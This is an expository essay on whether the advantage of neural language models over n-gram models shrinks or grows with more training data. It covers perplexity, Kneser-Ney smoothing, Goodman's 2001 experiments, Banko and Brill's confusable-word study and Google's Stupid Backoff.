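# N-gram and neural language models: does the neural advantage vanish or grow with more training data?

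## N-gram and neural language models, and how the gap between them can change with data

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words before it. Speech recognisers, translation systems and spelling correctors have used such models for decades to choose between candidate sentences, and today's chatbots run on very large ones. For most of that history the standard design was the n-gram model, which predicts the next word from counts of short word sequences. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) traces the mathematics to Andrei Markov, who used it in 1913 to predict vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. Neural language models, which turn words into learned vectors and compute the probabilities with a neural network, are now the standard design.

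Researchers have long disagreed about how much the advantage of neural language models over n-gram models depends on the amount of training text. Many once expected n-gram models to catch up with more sophisticated models given enough text. A nearly opposite view is that neural models needed a great deal of text before they could outperform n-gram models at all. Judging either view requires a way to score language models, a rough idea of how the two kinds work, and a way to separate the weaknesses that more text can fix from those it can't.

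### Scoring a prediction

Take a text that was not in the training data, and look up the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. If that probability was p, then encoding the word with the model's help costs −log₂ p bits: one bit for a probability of a half, about ten bits for one in a thousand. The average cost per word is the model's cross-entropy, or loss. Perplexity is two to the power of the cross-entropy:

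cross-entropy H = −(1/N) · Σ log₂ P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

perplexity = 2^H

Here N is the number of words in the test text. Lower is better on both scales. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so a model that gives 100 words equal probability has a perplexity of 100. Jurafsky and Martin trained three models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. The model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962 (9.9 bits), the one that used the previous word had 170 (7.4 bits), and the one that used the previous two words had 109 (6.8 bits).

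The same improvement can look much larger in perplexity than in bits. A technique that cuts perplexity by 10%, from 100 to 90, cuts the loss in bits by about 2%, from 6.64 to 6.49. Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, suspected that researchers favoured perplexity because a 20% reduction sounds much better than a third of a bit.

A given percentage cut in perplexity is always the same number of bits, but its share of the loss varies. *Statistical Language Models Based on Neural Networks* (Mikolov, 2012) tabulates this for a 30% cut, which is worth 0.51 bits at any starting perplexity but is 4.7% of the loss for a model at perplexity 2,000 and 7.7% for one at 100. Bits are therefore the safer unit for comparing models across amounts of data. Since every model improves with more data, a constant lead in bits will look like a growing one when reported as a percentage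 of the loss.

Perplexities are also comparable only between models with the same vocabulary. A lower perplexity does not guarantee a better product, so speech researchers report word error rate as well, which is the share of words a recogniser gets wrong.

### Counting word sequences

An n-gram model assumes that the next word depends only on the previous n−1 words, which is a drastic simplification. A bigram model (n = 2) uses one previous word and a trigram model uses two. Training only requires counting. For example, the probability of "book" after "a" is the number of times "a book" occurs in the training text, divided by the number of times "a" occurs.

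Chen and Goodman (1998), in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, work through an example with a training text of three sentences: "John read Moby Dick", "Mary read a different book" and "She read a book by Cher". One sentence in three starts with "John", "read" always follows "John", "a" follows "read" two times in three, and so on. Multiplying the fractions gives "John read a book" a probability of about 0.06. But "Cher read a book" gets zero, because in the training text nothing follows "Cher" except the end of the sentence. A speech recogniser with this model could never output that sentence, however clear the audio.

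Larger corpora still leave most possible word sequences unseen. Jurafsky and Martin count 884,647 words in Shakespeare's works, 29,066 of them distinct, which makes 844 million possible word pairs. Even if Shakespeare had never repeated a pair, his works could contain only about one in a thousand of them. There are 7 × 10¹⁷ possible four-word sequences.

Smoothing moves some probability from word sequences that occurred in the training data to sequences that did not, usually based on a shorter context. In Goodman's example, "party on" occurs 20 times in a corpus and is never followed by "Tuesday". A trigram model can still make a reasonable estimate from the words that follow "on" alone. A backoff model uses the shorter context only when the longer sequence has a count of zero, while an interpolated model always averages the estimates from both contexts. Interpolation typically works better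 because counts of one or two also give poor estimates, and backoff does not use the shorter context to correct them.

The strongest standard method is interpolated Kneser-Ney smoothing. For a bigram model, the probability of a word w after a word v is

P(w | v) = max(c(v w) − d, 0) / c(v) + λ(v) · N(w) / N

Here c is a count in the training text, and d is a fixed discount between 0 and 1 that we subtract from the count of every pair that occurred. The weight λ(v) is d times the number of distinct words found after v, divided by c(v), which equals the total probability that the discount removes from the words seen after v. N(w) is the number of distinct words found before w, and N is the sum of N(w) over the vocabulary.

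Kneser-Ney smoothing uses N(w) as its fallback, which ranks words by how many different words they follow rather than by how often they occur. "Francisco" may be very common in a newspaper corpus, but it occurs almost only after "San", so it is a bad guess after any other word. It therefore has a low N(w), while "Tuesday", which follows many different words, has a high one.

The same thing happens in the three sentences above. "Book" and "a" both occur twice, but "book" follows two different words and "a" follows only "read". With a discount of one half, the formula gives "book" a probability of 0.06 after "Cher", and "a" only 0.03. "Read", which follows three different words, gets 0.09, up from zero with the raw counts. Modified Kneser-Ney, which uses three discounts instead of one, usually does slightly better.

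### What a neural model shares

Kneser-Ney smoothing doesn't connect "Tuesday" with "Monday", because a table of counts treats any two different words as unrelated. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) replaced the table with a network that represents each word as a vector of numbers (30, 60 or 100 in the paper's experiments) and computes the probabilities of the next word from the vectors of the previous few words. Training adjusts the vectors and the network together. Words that occur in similar places tend to end up with similar vectors, and because the output varies smoothly with the vectors, similar contexts give similar predictions. Training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" thus raises the probability of "A dog was running in a room" and of every other mixture of the two sentences. An n-gram model would need pieces of each variant in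 its training data.

A second advantage of neural models is that they can use longer contexts. The number of possible n-grams grows exponentially with the length of the context, while the number of parameters in Bengio and colleagues' network grows only in proportion to it. Later designs (recurrent networks, then transformers) are not limited to a window of a few words. Mikolov illustrates the need for longer contexts with the sentence "The sky above our heads is blue", in which the word that predicts "blue" is "sky", five words back. That is too far back for a 4-gram model but not for a 10-gram model, although the 10-gram model's training data would need to include nearly every phrase that might come between the two words.

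### Two claims about data

The dispute comes down to two claims.

**Claim (a):** the advantage of better models vanishes as training data grows.

**Claim (b):** neural models win only when training data is large.

Mikolov traces claim (a) to Goodman, whose combined refinements of the n-gram model cut perplexity by 50% on a small training set but by only 41% on the largest. According to Mikolov, some researchers concluded that they should collect as much text as possible and build simple n-gram models from it, in some cases without much care even for the smoothing. Mikolov instead expected that, if language has patterns that counting cannot capture, a model that can capture them would gain a larger advantage as the training text grew.

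Claim (b) is harder to attribute to anyone. It has some intuitive appeal, since a neural network starts from random weights and has to learn what words have in common, whereas n-gram counts are of some use from the first page of text. Occasional results also seem to fit it. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), for example, a 5-gram model did surprisingly well against BabyBERTa, a small transformer, when both learned from the same transcripts of speech to children. This result is only suggestive, because the test measured grammatical judgements rather than perplexity.

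Claims (a) and (b) appear to conflict, which raises the question of whether both can be right. According to (a), more training data favors the simpler n-gram model, while according to (b), it favors the neural model.

### What more text can and cannot repair

Grangier and Iter (2021), in *The Trade-offs of Domain Adaptation for Neural Language Models*, set out a standard way to divide up a model's loss:

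loss = entropy + approximation error + estimation error

The entropy is the uncertainty of the language itself, which even a perfect predictor would face, so no model's loss can fall below it. The approximation error is the gap between the entropy and the lowest loss that a given type of model could achieve with ideal settings. The estimation error is the additional loss from having to learn the settings from a limited sample. More text shrinks only the estimation error. A more flexible type of model has a lower approximation error but, on the same amount of text, a higher estimation error. The formulas that researchers now fit to the losses of large models can use the same division, as in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022).

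An n-gram model of fixed order n uses the previous n−1 words as context. A table of counts can represent any pattern within that window, so the model's approximation error comes entirely from the context it leaves out. Its estimation error goes to zero as the training text grows. In the Kneser-Ney formula, c(v) grows for every context v that occurs in the language, so the discount d becomes negligible beside it. Because the vocabulary is finite, λ(v) goes to zero too. This leaves the relative frequency, which converges on the true probability. The loss therefore tends to the entropy of a word given the previous n−1 words.

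The loss stays at this limit. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, describe the limit as a property of the text alone that falls as the context gets longer. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) counts the extra loss from a short context as part of the unavoidable loss for that context length, not as approximation error, but this different label doesn't change the arithmetic.

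Two n-gram models of the same order therefore approach the same limit, even if their smoothing differs, as long as the smoothing fades as the counts grow. Smoothing corrects poor estimates, and these disappear with enough data. For improvements of this sort, claim (a) is close to a theorem. Less obviously, the claim also covers a neural network restricted to the same n−1 words. Sharing information between similar words lets such a network learn faster but cannot take it below the limit for that window, and a network of fixed size may well stop a little above it.

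However, reaching that limit can take more text than any corpus will ever contain. Bengio and colleagues point out that the joint distribution of ten consecutive words from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 10⁵⁰ free parameters. In practice, people with more text also tend to raise n, which lowers the limit and pushes the estimation error back up.

An improvement that lengthens the context is a different matter, because it changes the limit itself. An invented example gives a feel for the sizes involved. None of these numbers is a measurement. Let D be the amount of training text in millions of words, and suppose three models have these losses in bits per word:

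- an n-gram model: 6.0 + 3 · D^(−0.25)
- the same model with better smoothing: 6.0 + 2.4 · D^(−0.25)
- a model with a longer context: 5.0 + 4.5 · D^(−0.25)

The first term in each formula is the value the loss approaches as training data grows (entropy plus approximation error), and the second is the estimation error.

| Training text (invented example) | N-gram loss | Better smoothing | Longer context | Lead of better smoothing over n-gram | Lead of longer context over n-gram |
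|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | 9.00 | 8.40 | 9.50 | 0.60 | −0.50 |
| 10 million | 7.69 | 7.35 | 7.53 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 100 million | 6.95 | 6.76 | 6.42 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| 1 billion | 6.53 | 6.43 | 5.80 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| 10 billion | 6.30 | 6.24 | 5.45 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

Better smoothing initially improves on the plain n-gram model by 0.6 bits, which cuts perplexity by about a third. By 10 billion words, the improvement shrinks to 0.06 bits, or about 4%. The longer-context model starts half a bit behind the plain n-gram model, overtakes it near 5 million words, and is 0.85 bits ahead at 10 billion, with its lead approaching a full bit.

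Both claims can hold, for different kinds of improvement. Someone who tested only smoothing would conclude (a), while someone who tested only the longer-context model, first on a little text and then on a lot, would conclude (b). Both would have measured correctly, but neither could generalize from one kind of improvement to better models as a whole.

The example also shows that such results can easily mislead, because the crossover depends on the baseline. The longer-context model needs about 19 million words, instead of 5 million, to overtake the n-gram model with better smoothing. A crossover also doesn't prove that two models have different limits. In the journal version of their study, Chen and Goodman (1999) found that Jelinek-Mercer smoothing, a simple form of interpolation, beat a backoff method called Katz smoothing on small training sets and lost to it on large ones, although both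 methods smoothed the same n-gram counts.

A shrinking lead is just as ambiguous. If the longer-context model in the example had an estimation error of 2.5 · D^(−0.25) instead of 4.5 · D^(−0.25), it would lead from the first million words, by 1.5 bits, and claim (b) would be false. Its lead would shrink steadily as the text grew, as expected under claim (a), but would level off at one bit without vanishing. Over a narrow range of data sizes, that curve would be hard to distinguish from one that falls to zero.

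## Goodman's 2001 measurements of gains that shrank with more data

Measurements over a wide range of data are needed to tell whether a lead levels off or vanishes. Goodman, then at Microsoft Research, published such measurements in August 2001. The training sets ranged from 100,000 to 284 million words, and the models included most of the promising improvements to n-gram models since 1987. Claim (a) goes back to these measurements, but they only partly support it. As the training text grew, some gains shrank and others increased, while the total gain fell by about a quarter.

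### The models and the text

All the text came from a corpus of North American business news. Goodman trained on 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 284 million words, using the same vocabulary of 58,546 words each time. The test text was 20,000 words from 1994, and the largest training set excluded *Wall Street Journal* articles from that year.

The baseline was a trigram model with Katz smoothing, a backoff method that was common in speech recognisers. Goodman tried six changes to it, separately and together:

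- Kneser-Ney smoothing replaces Katz smoothing.
- 5-grams use four words of context instead of two.
- Skipping adds contexts with a word left out, so that "Show Stan a good time" helps to predict "time" after "Show John a good".
- Clustering groups similar words, so that "party on Wednesday" makes "party on Tuesday" more likely.
- Caching adds counts from the document so far, because a word that has occurred once is likely to occur again.
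- Sentence mixtures use a separate model for each type of sentence, such as stock-market reports or general news.

A combination of all six techniques has dozens of weights and discounts. Goodman tuned them jointly on separate text for each training size, so a technique was unlikely to look bad merely because its settings suited a different amount of data.

### A total gain that fell by a quarter

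The full combination cut perplexity by 50% on the smallest training set and by 41% on the largest. In bits, the gain fell from 1.0 to about 0.76, or roughly 0.07 bits for every tenfold increase in data. At that rate, it would reach zero at around 10¹⁹ words. This extrapolation gives an idea of how far the gain is from vanishing, but it rests on only two points and is not a forecast.

Part of the decline comes from special treatment of the smallest training set. On 100,000 words, the full combination initially beat the baseline by only 0.91 bits, because clusters learned from so little text were poor. Goodman then mixed in an ordinary 5-gram model, which raised the gain to 1.006 bits. He conceded that this had no practical value but wrote that it "does allow a nice title for the paper". The addition made essentially no difference on larger sets. With the same method at every size, the gain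 fell from 0.91 bits to 0.76.

In an earlier version of the experiment, reported a year before in *Putting It All Together*, Goodman combined the same six techniques on the same corpus and found that the total reduction in perplexity grew with more data. It rose from 41.7% on 100,000 words to 42.9%, 43.4% and finally 45.0% on 290 million words. In bits, the gain rose from 0.78 to 0.86.

Two differences between the experiments probably explain most of the reversal. The earlier one used the same number of clusters for every training size, and on 100,000 words the combination did better without any clusters. In 2001 Goodman chose the number separately for each size, which helped the smallest set most. The largest training set also changed. In the earlier experiment it apparently included other articles from 1994, and text so close to the test articles is especially useful to a 5-gram model,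 which benefits from repeated phrases. If this is right, whether the total rose or fell depended on choices that have little to do with the value of data in general.

The gains from individual techniques are more informative than the total gain. The earlier paper lists each gain as a percentage, and the table below converts these to bits. The first row compares two trigram models that differ only in smoothing. The other rows each give the gain from adding one technique to a trigram model with Kneser-Ney smoothing.

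| Gain in bits per word | 100,000 words | 1 million | 10 million | 290 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneser-Ney instead of Katz smoothing | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Caching | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Clustering | −0.44 | −0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Skipping | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Sentence mixtures | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 5-grams | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.37 |

### Gains that shrank

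The advantage of Kneser-Ney smoothing fell by more than two-thirds (first row of the table). This is expected, because better smoothing reduces only the estimation error.

Chen and Goodman had found a more extreme case with one of the crudest smoothing methods, which adds a small constant to every count. It usually did far worse than their baseline, a simple form of Jelinek-Mercer smoothing, but for bigrams it matched the baseline by 10 million sentences of training data.

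They also explained why Katz smoothing overtakes the full version of Jelinek-Mercer smoothing as the training text grows. For trigrams, this happened somewhere between 50,000 and 100,000 sentences (very roughly one to two million words). Katz smoothing hardly alters large counts, which are reliable, while Jelinek-Mercer smoothing corrects small ones better. With more training text, more of the test text consists of word sequences with large counts, so Katz smoothing does better. This change in ranking was part of why Goodman ran every experiment in 2001 at several training sizes. Kneser-Ney smoothing was the best method at every size in the earlier comparison.

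The effect of clustering is harder to read from the table, because the earlier paper's method made results so much worse on small training sets. With the better methods of 2001, the gain was about 0.2 bits on small sets and about 0.1 on the largest. Goodman found this unsurprising because clustering is a technique for dealing with sparse data. Clusters let the model use counts for "party on Wednesday" when it has few for "party on Tuesday", which helps less as the counts for "party on Tuesday" grow. The clustered trigram still uses only the previous two words, so clustering reduces estimation error but doesn't change how well a trigram model could do with unlimited data. The gain should therefore eventually vanish, although about half of it remained after a 2,840-fold increase in data.

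The gain from caching shrank the most, from about 0.6 bits to 0.23, but caching probably doesn't belong with smoothing and clustering, because it reduces both kinds of error. With 100,000 words of training text, many words in the vocabulary have no counts at all, and the current document supplies some. This extra data matters less as the main training set grows. But a cache also uses information from hundreds of words back, which a trigram model cannot do however much text it is trained on. The gain should therefore level off above zero, as in the example of a shrinking lead that approaches one bit. Goodman's data are consistent with this, but they don't cover large enough training sets to confirm it.

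### Gains that grew

5-grams added almost nothing with 100,000 words of training data, but on the largest training set they helped more than any other technique. Chen and Goodman had seen the same trend, and in their tests the advantage of 5-grams over trigrams passed 0.2 bits after several million sentences. Two more words of context lower the approximation error, but most four-word contexts are rare, so the model needs a lot of text to benefit from the longer context.

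The benefit of longer n-grams also depended on the smoothing method. With Katz smoothing, Goodman found that 5-grams did worse than trigrams on small and medium training sets. Katz smoothing gives too much weight to counts of one, which are more common for longer sequences.

Because of this dependence, more data can make Kneser-Ney smoothing matter either less or more. It matters less in a trigram model, but more in the full combination, which includes 5-grams. In Goodman's earlier paper, removing Kneser-Ney smoothing from the combination raised perplexity by 15% with 100,000 words of training data and by 23% with 290 million. More text makes longer contexts worth using, but the counts for those contexts are again small. Chen and Goodman made the general point that anyone with enough data to do without smoothing can almost always improve the model by enlarging it, and the larger model needs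 smoothing again.

Even trigram models still needed smoothing with 10 million sentences of training text. Chen and Goodman found that about 40% of the total loss on the test text came from trigrams that had never occurred in training.

Sentence mixtures grew more steadily. The model computes the probability of the sentence under each type and takes a weighted sum:

P(w₁ … w_N) = Σⱼ σⱼ · Πᵢ P(wᵢ | wᵢ₋₂ wᵢ₋₁, type j)

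Here σⱼ is the weight of type j before the sentence begins. Each factor uses only two words of context, but the sum links words across the whole sentence. If a sentence opens with many numbers and company names, the stock-market type accounts for more of the sum, and the model gives numbers a higher probability later on. Sentence mixtures therefore lower the approximation error, but dividing the training text among many types leaves less for each. Goodman measured a gain of at most about 0.1 bits on 100,000 words and nearly 0.3 bits on 284 million. On the largest set, the gain kept growing up to 64 types, whereas researchers had typically used four to eight.

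Some of this gain overlaps with the gain from 5-grams. On the largest set, 32 sentence types improved a trigram model by 0.27 bits but a 5-gram model by only 0.18. Even so, Goodman called the result one of the most interesting in the research and wrote that it "bodes well for the future of sentence mixture models", because training sets would grow along with computers. This result, from the same report, is the opposite of what claim (a) predicts.

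Skipping is the clearest case because Goodman tested it in two forms. When added to a 5-gram model, it only rearranged the same four words of context. The gain peaked near 10 million words of training data and then declined, presumably because the 5-gram model by then had enough data to make skipping less useful. In a trigram model, skipping added words from further back, and the gain was still growing at 284 million words. The results for skipping therefore fit claim (a) only when it added no new context.

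### A plateau at five to seven words

Goodman trained Kneser-Ney models of orders 1 to 10 and 20 to find out how much context n-gram models could use. With 100,000 words of training data, the improvement stopped at trigrams. With the largest training set, moving from 4-grams to 5-grams gained 0.06 bits, 6-grams added another 0.02 and 7-grams 0.01, and higher orders gained nothing more.

The plateau moved to longer contexts as the training text grew, which suggests that the obstacle was a shortage of counts for long sequences. Words more than six places back do matter for prediction, since caching gained 0.23 bits on the largest set from words that were mostly much further back. The experiment found the point at which more context stops improving a table of counts built from 284 million words of text.

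### A contest with the first neural model

Bengio and colleagues had published a first version of their neural language model in 2000. They trained it on 800,000 words of the Brown corpus, a collection of varied English texts. The network had a perplexity of 265 on its own and 258 when they averaged its predictions with those of their baseline, a trigram model with a perplexity of 348.

They shared the data with Goodman, who reproduced the baseline almost exactly (350.6) and then tried stronger n-gram models on the same text. The best was a mixture of 5-gram models that treated the context as words, clusters or both. It had no cache and used four words of context, while the network used five.

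| Model, trained on 800,000 words | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Trigram, simple smoothing (the original baseline) | 348 |
| Trigram, Kneser-Ney smoothing | 316 |
| Clustered 4-gram or 6-gram, Kneser-Ney smoothing | 271 |
| Neural network alone | 265 |
| Neural network mixed with the original trigram | 258 |
| Best n-gram mixture | 254.6 |

The network beat its original baseline by 0.43 bits. Kneser-Ney smoothing alone removes about a third of that lead. The best n-gram mixture removes all of it and comes out 0.02 bits ahead of the network, a difference Goodman called meaningless.

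Goodman nevertheless wrote that the network's "results really are very good" and considered the approach very promising. The network's best version relied entirely on the weak trigram model for rare words, so using a trigram with Kneser-Ney smoothing instead would probably have improved it considerably. Goodman also proposed mixing the network with a clustered model to see how much of their gains would add up.

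That verdict seems right. A fairly small network had matched the most elaborate n-gram mixture that an expert could build from the same kind of input. It had done so on less than a million words, which is some evidence against claim (b). The network also made some use of distant words. When Bengio and colleagues varied the amount of context in one version, perplexity fell from 291 with three words to 281 with five and 279 with eight. By comparison, extending an n-gram model's context from two words to four gained only about 0.02 bits on a million words of business news.

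Bengio and colleagues also trained on 32 million words of French-language proceedings of the Canadian parliament. Their best network, again mixed with a trigram, reached a perplexity of 44.8, against 54.1 for the trigram alone. The lead was 0.27 bits, down from 0.43 on the smaller corpus, but the language, subject matter and vocabulary also differed, and the networks were still too small to fit the larger corpus. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how more text would affect a network that grew with it.

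### "All hope abandon, ye who enter here"

Much of the 2001 report's reputation for pessimism must come from a section near the end, which takes its title from the inscription over the gate of hell in Dante. Goodman labelled it a "long rambling cynical diatribe" in the margin and recommended it to graduate students thinking of working on language models. In it, he mainly argued that trigram models were still standard because no known improvement was worth the extra memory and time it required.

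The full combination was roughly 32 times the size of an ordinary trigram model. To run it, Goodman's program had to read the test text in advance and store only the counts it would need. The individual techniques also had problems. Clustering was incompatible with the compact storage that made recognisers fast, and Kneser-Ney smoothing made no difference once engineers had discarded rare n-grams to save space, as they usually did. Caching could "lock in" mistakes. If a recogniser transcribes "recognize speech" as "wreck a nice beach", the cache makes "beach" more likely the next time the user says "speech".

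The benefits for speech recognition were modest as well. Goodman used the models to choose among a recogniser's 100 best guesses for each of about 600 utterances. The combined model without caching cut the word error rate by 8.9% relative to the baseline. Caching accounted for most of the perplexity gains on small and medium training sets, but it did not improve recognition when the cache contained the recogniser's own output.

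Goodman suspected that perplexity was misleading and proposed a thought experiment. Suppose we add x% of the test text to the training text. A powerful enough model will then predict that part with a loss of almost zero bits, and the recogniser will get it right. The loss and the word error rate both fall by x%, so they should be proportional. Chen and Goodman had earlier compared 20 trigram models in a recogniser and found that word error rate rose almost linearly with loss, by 5.4 percentage points per bit. If this holds in general, a 10% cut in perplexity, which lowers the loss by only about 2%, will reduce a recogniser's errors very little.

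Goodman's last complaint was that many papers proposed ways to use the distant words that trigram models ignore, but compared these methods with a plain trigram model instead of a well-smoothed 5-gram or a trigram with a cache. In the comparison with the neural network, for example, changing the baseline turned a lead of 0.43 bits into a tie.

None of these arguments depends on gains vanishing with more data. A technique too slow for a product in 2001 may be fast enough ten years later, and a gain too small to reduce errors noticeably may still persist as the training data grows. Goodman came closest to recommending data over better models in one remark, that simply using more training text could probably bring improvements comparable to those of complex models. That remark concerns the easiest way to improve results, and a better model could still keep its advantage on the larger training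 set.

### From "declines" to "vanishes"

Goodman used moderate wording, writing that on larger data sets "the improvement declines" and that the value of clustering "decreases with training data". Mikolov later used stronger wording in a thesis meant to challenge the pessimistic view. In one chapter he wrote, accurately, that the gains from some techniques "tend to decrease", but elsewhere he wrote that the gains from clustering "tend to vanish" and that those from many advanced techniques "vanish", citing Goodman each time. On Goodman's largest training set, clustering still gave an improvement of about 0.1 bits, and the gain from sentence mixtures had nearly tripled.

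## The argument for more data and simpler models, 2001 to 2014

Banko and Brill, who were also at Microsoft, measured the effect of more text in the same year as Goodman, 2001. In *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, they used a simpler task and trained on up to a billion words, about three and a half times Goodman's largest set. Google later made a similar case with translation systems that used more than a trillion words. These results are convincing evidence that more text helps, but much weaker evidence that the choice of model stops mattering. None of the tests included a neural language model.

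### Choosing between "its" and "it's"

Banko and Brill's task was to pick the right word from a set that writers often confuse, such as "its" and "it's". This is like predicting a word from a very short list of candidates, except that the program also sees the words that follow. The training data does not need to be labeled by hand, because any well-edited text already contains the right answers. Even so, earlier researchers had used less than a million words.

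Banko and Brill collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature. They tested on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, held out from the training text, and averaged the results over ten sets of confusable words. They compared five learning methods without tuning any of them. The simplest was in effect a backoff model that relied only on counts. It looked up the two words on either side of the gap and chose the candidate that had occurred most often between them. If that pair had never occurred, it tried the preceding word alone, then the following word alone, and finally chose the most common candidate overall.

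With 10 million words of training text, the counting method beat every other method trained on 1 million. Even the worst method needed about 20 million words to beat the best one trained on 1 million. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in text and was still rising at a billion words.

Banko and Brill also showed how easy it was to miss this. They first trained one of the better methods, winnow, on growing portions of a million-word corpus and plotted its accuracy against corpus size on a linear scale. The curve seemed to flatten, suggesting that more text would bring only minor gains. But any curve that rises by a constant amount with each tenfold increase in data will appear to level off on such a plot, because going from 900,000 words to a million multiplies the data by only about 1.1.

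Banko and Brill suggested that researchers put considerably more effort into enlarging their corpora, instead of comparing methods on small ones. This was good advice for someone choosing between a year's work on a better method and ten times as much text. It applied best to tasks with free labels. They estimated that checking the part of speech of every word in a billion-word corpus by hand would cost $15 million. Language models need no such labels, so the argument suits them particularly well.

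However, comparing 10 million words with 1 million gives the counting method ten times as much text as its rivals. When all the methods had the same amount, the counting method was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. More text therefore favoured the more elaborate methods, which is the reverse of claim (a). A plausible explanation is that a table of neighbouring words fills up quickly but leaves out most of the sentence. This explanation is uncertain because Banko and Brill state that all five methods used identical features, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the counting method. They concluded that they had "no reason to believe" that rankings from a million words would hold on larger corpora.

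They then read a sample of the mistakes that winnow still made after training on a billion words. They attributed 57% to sparse contexts, in which a helpful word was present but had not occurred in the training text. One example was "It's baseball's only team-owned spring training site". Another 42% came from ambiguous contexts, such as "It's like you're king of the hill", where the features winnow used were not enough to determine the right word. The remaining 1% were errors in the newspaper.

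This is close to a hand count of estimation error and approximation error. More text or clustering could fix the larger group of mistakes. More text would not fix the other 42%, whose share must grow as the rest disappear. The exact split applies only to winnow, and would presumably be worse for a method that used just two neighbouring words.

### Word frequencies that do not settle

Curran and Osborne (2002), in *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, tested Banko and Brill's suggestion on a very simple statistic, the frequency of a single word. They tracked how their estimates of word frequencies changed over a corpus of a billion words. Many estimates converged, but some did not. They concluded that a large corpus is not enough by itself and that researchers must still pay attention to the statistical model.

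The finding matters because the usual argument for counting depends on a fixed probability for the counts to converge on. A politician's name may be common in the news for a few months and then almost disappear. Its frequency in a corpus depends on which months and newspapers the corpus covers, and more text may change the estimate without making it more accurate for the next document. If this is why some estimates failed to settle, a model that adapts to the current document, as Goodman's did with a cache, has an advantage that a larger table of counts will not remove. The loss is an average over all words, though, so a few unstable ones may raise it only slightly.

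### A trillion words at Google

Statistical translation systems of the 2000s used a translation model to score how well a candidate sentence preserved the meaning of the original, and an n-gram language model to score its fluency. The translation model had to be trained on texts with existing translations, which are scarce, while the language model could be trained on any text in the target language. Even in 2013, the organisers of a translation contest could give participants 7 billion tokens of English but French translations for only 1 billion of them, as Heafield (2013) notes in *Efficient Language Modeling Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Machine Translation*. The language model was therefore the easiest part of the system to enlarge.

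Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, recall a 2005 talk by Franz Och of Google that one of them attended. Och showed a bar chart on which translation quality rose by about the same amount each time the language model's training text doubled, up to more than a trillion words. Established academics worried about their grant applications, and doctoral students about their unfinished dissertations. Franz and Brants (2006), in *All Our N-gram are Belong to You*, summed up Google's experience with the phrase "there's no data like more data".

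Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, published the method. They trained on up to 2 trillion tokens, and their largest model held 300 billion n-grams. Kneser-Ney smoothing was very expensive on this scale: for 31 billion words, it occupied 400 machines for two days. They therefore designed a much cruder method and called it Stupid Backoff:

S(w | context) = c(context w) / c(context), if the sequence occurred in the training text

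S(w | context) = 0.4 · S(w | shorter context), if it did not

Here c is a count, and the shorter context leaves out the earliest word. When no context remains, the score is the word's share of the training text. The method does not discount sequences that occurred in the training text, and it uses the same factor of 0.4 for every context.

Chen and Goodman's three sentences about John, Mary and Cher show what this leaves out. They contain 18 tokens, counting the end of each sentence as one. "Read" never follows "Cher", so Stupid Backoff multiplies the overall frequency of "read", 3 in 18, by 0.4 to get 0.067, not far from the 0.09 that Kneser-Ney smoothing gives. But Stupid Backoff gives "book" and "a" the same score, 0.044, because each occurs twice, whereas Kneser-Ney smoothing makes "book" twice as likely as "a" because "book" follows a wider variety of words. The end of the sentence,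 the only thing that follows "Cher", scores 1. The scores after "Cher" add up to 1.33, so they aren't probabilities and can't be evaluated with perplexity.

Brants and colleagues instead compared the two methods by the BLEU scores of the translations they produced. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human translation. Stupid Backoff scored lower than Kneser-Ney smoothing when the training text was small, but the gap narrowed as the text grew. On the largest collection, of 1.8 trillion tokens, they used only Stupid Backoff, which took one day on 1,500 machines. Per word of training text, that is about one-thirtieth of the machine time Kneser-Ney smoothing had needed.

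The better method did lose its advantage here as data grew. But both methods are n-gram methods that start from the same counts, so the result extends Goodman's finding about Kneser-Ney and Katz smoothing to much larger corpora. The test included no neural model, or any other model that uses more distant words, so it does not show whether such a model's advantage would also shrink.

The narrowing gap in BLEU may also understate how much the language models still differ in prediction. A translation system combines the language model's score with those of several other components, which can hide some of its mistakes. BLEU also rewards matching phrases, and Saphra and colleagues note an early concern that it might favour phrase-based systems.

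Saphra and colleagues offer broader evidence for the more-data view. Academic researchers often used grammatical structure to improve translation systems trained on little text, and Google tested the promising ideas at full scale. Yet the final version of Google's statistical system was a lookup table of phrases. This suggests that grammar helped less as the amount of text grew, or at least that it no longer helped enough to justify the effort. The evidence is indirect, since a company may also reject a method for being slow. After a decade of phrase-based translation, the replacement was also a neural system rather than a larger table.

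### "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data"

"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data", a 2009 essay by Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google, is the best-known statement of the argument for more data. They argued that speech recognition and translation had advanced faster than other language tasks because people already transcribe and translate for other purposes, which produces enormous training sets. They wrote that simple models with a lot of data "trump more elaborate models based on less data".

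The core of their argument is sound. Phrases that are individually rare together make up a large part of any text, so a model that counts each one keeps information that a short list of general rules loses. The elaborate models they had in mind were mostly attempts to write such rules, often by hand.

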